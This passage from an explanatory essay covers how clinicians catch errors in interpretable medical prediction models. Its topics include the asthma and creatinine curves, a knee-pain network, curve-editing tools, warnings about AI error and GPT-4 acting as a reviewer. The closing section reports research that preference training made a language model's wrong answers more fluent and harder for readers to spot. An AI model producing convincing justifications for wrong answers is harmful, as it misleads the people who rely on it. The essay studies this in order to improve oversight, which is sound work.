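| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 27% | 18% |
| C | −0.4 | +1.4 | 27% | 8% |

The three versions make identical predictions for everyone in the records, so they have the same AUC, but version A shows diabetes as dangerous and the drug as irrelevant, while version C shows diabetes as protective. A method that takes inputs in rotation will tend towards version B, and one that always picks the most useful input may produce version A. Quirks of the sample can produce something like version C. The negative weight on the total number of rooms in the apartment-price model was similar to version C's diabetes term.

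A few exceptions in the data would not help much. Suppose ten patients have diabetes but do not take the drug. The three versions predict 2.7, 1.8 and 0.8 deaths among them, so a single death would be unsurprising under any of the three.

This also makes editing risky. A doctor who sees version C will rightly object to the diabetes term, because diabetes does not protect people. But deleting it leaves patients who have diabetes and take the drug with a score of −0.6, which raises their predicted risk from a correct 27% to 35%. To repair the model, the doctor would have to notice that the two terms belong together and change both.

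### Knee pain that radiologists' grades missed

Evidence from outside a model can sometimes show that a surprising pattern is right. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* cites a neural network by Pierson and colleagues that learned to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, rather than radiologists' ratings of arthritis severity. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point pain scale. The standard X-ray grade accounted for only 9% of this gap, which suggested that most of the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress. The network's score accounted for 43%. The paper says the network "eliminated" racial disparities, which is an exaggeration.

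The researchers compared the network's scores and the radiologists' grades with patients' own reports of pain, in 1,295 people whose X-rays had not been used in training. The network's scores explained 16% of the variation in pain, and the radiologists' grades explained 10%. When the researchers sorted the scores into five grades, these matched the radiologists' grades for only 49% of knees, so the network would have looked unreliable if the radiologists' grades had been the standard.

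The researchers tested other explanations for the network's success. To check whether it was simply recognising patients' race and predicting more pain for Black patients, they compared it with the standard grade within each racial, income and education group, and it predicted pain better in all of them. To check whether it was recognising the clinic, they trained it on four of the five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. It did better than the standard grade every time. Its score still predicted pain after they adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, site and drinking habits. Among patients who started with the same level of pain, those with worse scores were more likely to be in severe pain later.

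This is good evidence that the X-rays contain signs of pain that the standard grade misses, but the researchers could not identify those signs. All the X-rays came from one research project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative.

Another team used the same collection to show how easily a network can find spurious patterns. Healthcare in Europe reports that Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the bean predictions were moderately accurate and came with spurious heat maps. Hill and colleagues attribute such results to shortcuts and say the predictions "lack all face validity", meaning that nobody would find them reasonable.

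A radiologist could have found both results surprising, and rejecting them for that reason would have been right for the bean result but wrong for the pain result. Both networks also made accurate predictions for new patients from the same project, so that test could not separate the two cases either. The difference is that the pain researchers tested the most likely shortcuts and found that these could not explain the result.

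The bean example is convincing because the prediction is absurd. If a network had used the same shortcuts to predict how much people exercised, many readers would probably have believed that it detected signs of exercise in the joint, and a heat map might have strengthened that belief. The pain network's heat map highlighted the knee joint, where a radiologist would look, but Sourget and colleagues warn that a network can focus on the right region and still use the wrong feature.

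### Whether validation should come before explanation

The knee network passed many tests although nobody could explain it, and philosophers disagree about how much the lack of an explanation should matter. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) responds to a 2019 argument by Alex John London. London observed that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. On this view, patients need careful evidence that a treatment or model works. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, so London called a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

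Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, whose title calls current approaches to explainable AI a "false hope". Ghassemi and colleagues argue against using explanations in decisions about individual patients, and recommend rigorous validation as a more direct route to safety.

Much depends on what counts as validation. Aspirin was accepted because people who took it felt better, and modern drugs have to pass trials in which some patients receive the drug and others do not. The ordinary way to test a model, on held-back records, is much weaker, and a model with the asthma effect would pass. To validate that model as we validate drugs, a hospital would have to use it to decide on admissions and compare the results with those of ordinary care.

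London's argument therefore supports relying on trials of the decisions that a model guides, rather than on a high AUC on held-back records. But before such a trial, someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough to try on patients. The pneumonia researchers faced this decision when they rejected the neural nets. Reading a model can help with it, because a pattern like the one for asthma is a good reason not to start the trial.

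Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability on different grounds. They argue that an accurate model may not benefit patients, because the benefit depends on what clinicians do with its predictions. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, especially when they find the algorithm opaque. A less accurate model that clinicians understand and use could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues add that developers may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability because, as Rudin argues, interpretable models often predict just as well.

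An accurate model may not help the people who use it. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. On recordings of past calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not, because they rarely acted on the alerts.

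Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers distrusted the system, perhaps because it gave no reasons. It also raised many false alarms, which would be a good reason to distrust it. The trial did not test whether explanations would have helped. Explanations that only made dispatchers more willing to follow every alert would also have led them to act on more false alarms.

Interpretability could have the benefits Hatherley and colleagues describe without enabling experts to tell a discovery from an error. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the reasons for a judgement, from a justification, which shows that the judgement is a good one. A risk graph is an explanation in this sense. Amann and colleagues warn that clinicians may wrongly assume that a plausible association is causal, which amounts to mistaking an explanation for a justification.

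### Surprise as a reason to investigate

Supporters of interpretable models can make the more modest claim that surprise helps experts decide where to investigate. Caruana and colleagues say something close to this in their 2015 paper, where the strongest claim they felt able to make was that the graphs raise questions that need further analysis. They assumed that other accurate models contain similar jumps in risk, but that nobody notices or investigates them because those models are harder to read.

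Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model contains 100 patterns, of which 10 are harmful. Experts are surprised by 6 of the 10 harmful patterns and by 9 of the 90 sound ones. A surprising pattern then has a 6 in 15, or 40%, chance of being harmful, compared with 4 in 85, or about 5%, for the rest. In terms of odds:

odds after surprise = odds before × (share of harmful patterns that surprise ÷ share of sound patterns that surprise)

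In this example, the odds that a surprising pattern is harmful are 1/9 × (0.6 ÷ 0.1) = 6/9, or two to three. If the experts deleted every surprising pattern, they would lose nine sound patterns to stop six harmful ones. If they investigated the surprising patterns before deleting any, they would have to look closely at only 15 of the 100.

The benefit depends on the ratio in brackets, which compares how often harmful and sound patterns surprise experts. If both did so equally often, the ratio would be 1 and surprise would not help even in choosing what to investigate. The reviews in Münster and Boston could not measure this ratio. In the Boston study, the largest disagreements between clinicians and the data were a good place to start looking, but they were a poor basis for judging whether a pattern was wrong, because many were the clinicians' own mistakes.

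Surprise can help experts tell an error from a discovery only if they investigate it. They may instead make up an explanation for an odd curve, as the Münster reviewers caught themselves doing, and look no further. Experts who do investigate also need evidence that could prove them wrong, such as treatment records, another hospital's data or advice from the people who maintain the database. Retraining the model in several ways takes little effort, but it can only test whether a pattern is stable, not whether patients with asthma would be safe at home.

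Sometimes the reviewers will have to decide whether to keep a pattern even though the investigation was inconclusive. In the invented example, where a surprising pattern has a 40% chance of being harmful, deleting it is the better choice if keeping a harmful pattern is more than one and a half times as bad as losing a sound one. That is probably true for a model that decides who goes home with pneumonia, because keeping a harmful pattern may lead to a death, while losing a sound one may lead to an unnecessary hospital stay. If the model only helps a hospital plan how many beds it needs, the reviewers might reasonably keep the pattern.

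Even a perfect investigation of all 15 surprising patterns would leave four harmful patterns in the model, because those four look plausible and nobody would have a reason to question them.

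## What helps people catch errors that seeing the model does not reveal

A reviewer can overlook one odd bend among dozens of graphs, or notice it but have only the graph to judge it by. Most of the possible remedies add something beyond the graphs, such as a statistical test, treatment records, data from another hospital's patients, or a reminder that the model makes mistakes.

### Searching curves for jumps and reversals

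Lengerich and colleagues, who linked odd risk curves to treatment thresholds, also wrote a program that looks for such curves. It applies two tests to each curve in a GAM. Like the method in which clinicians rate rules before seeing the outcomes, it reduces what people have to examine.

One test looks for jumps. Wherever the curve has a step, the program replaces the step with a straight line between the neighbouring points and measures how much worse the straightened curve fits the patients' outcomes:

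jump score = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the straight line

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to what happened. Suppose there are four groups of 100 patients, ordered by blood pressure, with 10, 10, 20 and 20 deaths. A curve with a step predicts risks of 10%, 10%, 20% and 20%, while the straightened curve predicts 10%, 13.3%, 16.7% and 20%. The jump score is 0.9, so these deaths are about 2.5 times as probable under the step as under the straightened curve. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, the score would be 9 and the ratio about 8,000. The program also resamples the data 100 times to estimate how uncertain each result is.

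The other test finds reversals, the points where the curve switches between rising and falling. It reports peaks but ignores valleys, because many measurements have a healthy middle range with higher risk on both sides. The creatinine curve in the pneumonia data has a valley at 1 mg/dL, which is a healthy level, and a suspicious peak at 3.5.

Fatigue doesn't affect these tests, but they can only find odd shapes. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so it has no curve to search. The tests also miss cases where treatment has weakened a risk without reversing it. False alarms are likely too, because tree-based GAMs sometimes produce steps that don't reflect real changes in risk, and a step fitted to a set of patients will usually describe those same patients better than a straight line. Lengerich and colleagues do not report how many of the shapes their program flags are harmful.

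### Language models as reviewers

A language model is trained on a lot of medical text, so it might flag the asthma term even though the term's shape is not suspicious. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, tested GPT-4 on a GAM trained on the pneumonia data. They converted each graph into a list of intervals and risk scores and gave GPT-4 one graph at a time. The whole GAM came to 43,592 tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes), more than GPT-4 could process at once, but the longest graph needed only 2,345. They told GPT-4 to watch for abnormal patterns and later asked it to summarize the most surprising ones.

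GPT-4 flagged the falling risk at very high levels of creatinine and sodium, as well as some negative albumin values, which are impossible. It suggested that the creatinine pattern might come from a shortage of patients or from more aggressive care. It also listed falling risk at higher blood pressure as surprising, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients. The published summary does not mention asthma, chest pain or chronic lung disease.

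GPT-4 could also misread a graph. When the researchers asked about an 82-year-old's risk of dying, it converted the age term of 0.29 directly into a probability and answered 57.2%. The researchers know these models very well, but they call this answer correct even though it leaves out the model's baseline. With a baseline of about −2.2, as in the 2015 pneumonia model, the risk would be about 13%, which is much more plausible in a dataset where 11% of patients died.

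It is also unclear how much GPT-4 worked out from the graphs. The pneumonia records are not public, but papers about their odd patterns are, and GPT-4 may have learned from those papers. The older GPT-3.5 listed five surprises in a pneumonia model it had not been shown, including a lower death rate among smokers. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Lengerich and colleagues also found that moving a whole graph up or down could change a language model's description of it, even though the shift does not affect predictions if the baseline changes to match.

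*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes further tests on simple tasks, such as finding the biggest jumps in 31 graphs. GPT-4 did well, while GPT-3.5 found far fewer jumps. Newer models probably read graphs better, but reading a graph correctly is only part of a review. A better test would plant harmful patterns in unpublished data and count how many the language model flagged and how many false alarms it raised.

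### Checking the drop at very high creatinine

After a program or a person flags a pattern, someone has to judge it. The drop in risk at very high creatinine is a good example because several kinds of evidence are relevant to it.

An analyst could start by checking whether the drop also appears in data from other places and periods. It appears in pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals in the late 1980s and in much more recent records of intensive care patients in Boston, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample or a peculiarity of one hospital's records. But this doesn't make the curve safe to use. If doctors everywhere treat severe kidney failure aggressively, the pattern will appear everywhere, and a model that relies on it will pass every test on outside data. Outside data are much better at exposing local shortcuts, such as relying on differences between hospitals' X-rays.

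Treatment records can help explain the drop. The jumps in dialysis use in the Boston records make treatment a plausible cause, but the invented numbers below show how patients already on regular dialysis alone could produce a drop.

| | Creatinine 3 to 5 | Creatinine above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share already on regular dialysis | 10% | 60% |
| Risk of death for these patients | 12% | 12% |
| Risk of death for everyone else | 28% | 35% |
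| Risk of death for the whole group | 26.4% | 21.2% |

The overall risk falls even though a higher level is no safer for anyone. An analyst could test this explanation by removing the patients who were already on dialysis and redrawing the curve. If the drop disappeared, it would no longer suggest that patients with moderately high creatinine need dialysis sooner. If it remained, treatment in hospital would be a more likely cause. Simply comparing patients who did and did not receive dialysis would not work, because doctors tend to give it to the sickest.

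A threshold can also create a natural experiment, in which similar patients receive different treatment for reasons unrelated to their health. Patients with creatinine levels of 5.9 and 6.1 are nearly the same. Suppose that the share who receive dialysis rises from 20% to 50% between these levels, and that deaths fall from 30% to 27%. The estimated effect is the change in deaths divided by the change in treatment:

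(30% − 27%) / (50% − 20%) = 0.10

This would mean ten fewer deaths for every 100 additional patients who receive dialysis. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold and assumes that nothing else changes at that point. That assumption is doubtful because Lengerich and colleagues suggest that these patients also receive extra monitoring.

Researchers could test whether patients with moderately high creatinine would benefit from earlier treatment by randomly assigning them to early dialysis or usual care. Lengerich and colleagues cite no such trial. Even a clear result would not show how much risk untreated patients with very high creatinine face, so someone would still have to choose a value for that part of the curve, as with asthma.

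### Redrawing a curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for making such changes without writing code. Users select part of a risk function and can drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or set it to zero. They can also make it rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. The screen shows how each edit affects accuracy, overall and for particular groups, and which other characteristics the affected patients share. Users can undo any edit and record their reasons, and they must confirm every edit before saving the model. Editing functions have since been added to the software library that many researchers use to train these models, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023).

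A physician on the team used GAM Changer on a sepsis model trained on the records of 26,564 children. The model showed a peak in risk at a body temperature of about 96°F and several small dips during high fevers, none of which had a convincing physiological explanation. The physician smoothed them out, arguing that a child could die because their temperature happened to fall in one of the dips. A reviewer could similarly flatten the creatinine curve beyond its peak, so that the sickest patients never score lower than moderately sick ones. This would be safer than the original curve but would still not show the sickest patients' risk without treatment.

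The curve for breathing rate shows how an edit can go wrong. Risk should rise as breathing gets faster than normal, but the curve had small dips. Drawing a straight line through them would also have removed a long flat stretch between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. That stretch probably contained real information, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at these rates without having sepsis. The team kept it by choosing the tool that makes smaller changes.

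The team also edited the pneumonia model, removing the drop in risk after the age of 100 even though they accepted that it might be real. In a sample of 5,000 patients, this edit affected 28 people and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, lowering overall accuracy by 0.0004. A loss this small could come from deleting a real discovery or from deleting the asthma effect. An editor can use the accuracy display to notice a clumsy change, but not to tell which kind of pattern the change removed.

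The researchers also smoothed the jump at 86, whose cause nobody had established. They raised the predicted risk for patients slightly younger than 87 so that these patients would not miss care. The same edit could do harm in a hospital that reserved treatment for people likely to survive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the right edits depend on how the model is used, and give prostate cancer screening as a case where false alarms are the greater danger.

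Seven data scientists tested the program on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to change. The model gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt. Five participants thought this made sense, since these applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of whom did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant would not make the change without asking finance experts. One worried that with such a tool "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

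The study measured whether people liked the program and could use it, but not whether their edits made models safer. Wang and colleagues wrote that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model, and they planned to monitor its performance there. That would be a much better test. However, no edit could stop the model from partly reproducing doctors' earlier decisions, because it learned to predict which children had received treatment for sepsis.

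### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A doctor who receives a single prediction usually cannot edit the model or look into the history of its data. One of the simplest ways to help the doctor is to show a warning. The red-text warning in the apartment experiments was about a particular odd case, but a general warning can be shown without anyone spotting such a case first.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings about AI error in three preregistered experiments with students and online participants. Participants played doctors and classified pictures of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A fictitious AI gave advice on 60 pictures and was wrong on 10 of them, always those with a particular mix of colours (40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the others).

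| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors on pictures where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of the advice is correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
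| | Same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

The warning seems to have reduced errors on these pictures without making people distrust all the advice. On the other pictures, where the AI was right, people with its help made errors only about 1% to 2% of the time, with or without a warning. But the task was so easy that people could usually see the right answer for themselves, so even those who rejected the AI's advice would have made few errors. In a harder task, a warning might lead people to reject good advice that they needed.

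The size of the benefit is uncertain. The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but had no significant effect during the assisted part of the third, which used the same warning and nearly the same procedure. In the third experiment, people who got the warning still made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people who worked without AI.

People can know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still not recognise wrong advice when they see it. In the first experiment, participants who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that 22% of its advice was wrong. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 17%, yet they followed the wrong advice most often.

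People also kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning then misclassified the same kind of picture 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had used it with the warning and 6% for those who had never had its advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this carry-over, because only the group without a warning did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly, so the evidence that the warning helped is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

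### Explanations that send people back to the X-ray

A system can tell clinicians where to look for evidence instead of giving a general warning. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 medical students and doctors. Each participant judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with advice that was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no heat map or confidence score, so participants had to look at the X-ray to use it.

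When the advice was wrong, participants who could open the card switched their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for the others. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds rather than 4.3. The share of their time spent on the X-ray did not differ significantly, so they looked at it longer mostly because they took longer over the whole decision.

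The extra looking had little clear effect on participants' decisions. Those with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for those without it. Each group had 28 people, who each received six wrong recommendations, so the difference is about nine rejections out of 168 and could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. A higher rejection rate for wrong advice would not be enough by itself to show that, because people who distrusted the AI would also reject more of its correct advice.

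There is some evidence that the card did more than make people more suspicious. Participants accepted 37.5% of the wrong advice without a recorded attempt to check it when they had no card, compared with 31.0% when they had one. The card's effect on unchecked acceptance differed significantly between wrong and correct advice. But opening the card counted as a check, and only participants with the card could do that, so the comparison is biased in the card's favour. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

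The card may also work only when the evidence is visible and the clinician knows how to read it. It would not help a radiologist find a cue that is spread across the whole image or notice that the model gives too much weight to a sensible-looking feature.

Written explanations can also draw attention away from evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) studied non-experts who used an AI to check factual claims and could open the underlying evidence. They relied on this evidence throughout, but opened it less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. A wrong explanation that seems sound could therefore make people less likely to open the evidence that would reveal the error.

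### Whether a justification exposes a wrong answer

Language models usually produce their own justifications, either reasoning or an argument for the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether these help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a reader could judge it correctly without the justification. To get a score, they took the share of answers in each group that readers judged correctly after seeing the justification, then averaged the four shares.

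A balanced score gives equal weight to the model's right answers and its wrong ones, so readers can't score well by trusting the model every time. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, but will get a balanced score of only 0.5 because they accept all the wrong answers. A reader who rejects every answer also gets 0.5. The same approach would improve studies of clinicians, where a fall in the number of wrong answers accepted can hide a rise in the number of right answers rejected.

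In one experiment, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-style maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification, a difference of about four judgements out of about 150 in each condition. The justifications did not help these students, who could already solve many of the problems, but the sample is too small to show that the justifications made them less accurate.

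For the larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers. Justifications from more accurate models tended to be worse at exposing errors. Training one model on human preferences cut the readers' success with its hardest wrong answers to school arithmetic problems from 72% to 60%. The researchers suspect this training makes all answers more fluent, including wrong ones.

Rewriting the justifications in a simpler, more formal or more structured style did not reliably help, and on the arithmetic problems it always lowered the score. Adding new information worked better. For maths, the researchers compared each answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out disagreements, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised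 the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

These gains are modest, and the fact-checking method needs a checker with more knowledge than the model it checks. The language models that acted as readers agreed only moderately with the students. Zhu and colleagues did not test the rewritten justifications on people, who may skip the added warnings or reject a correct answer because of them.
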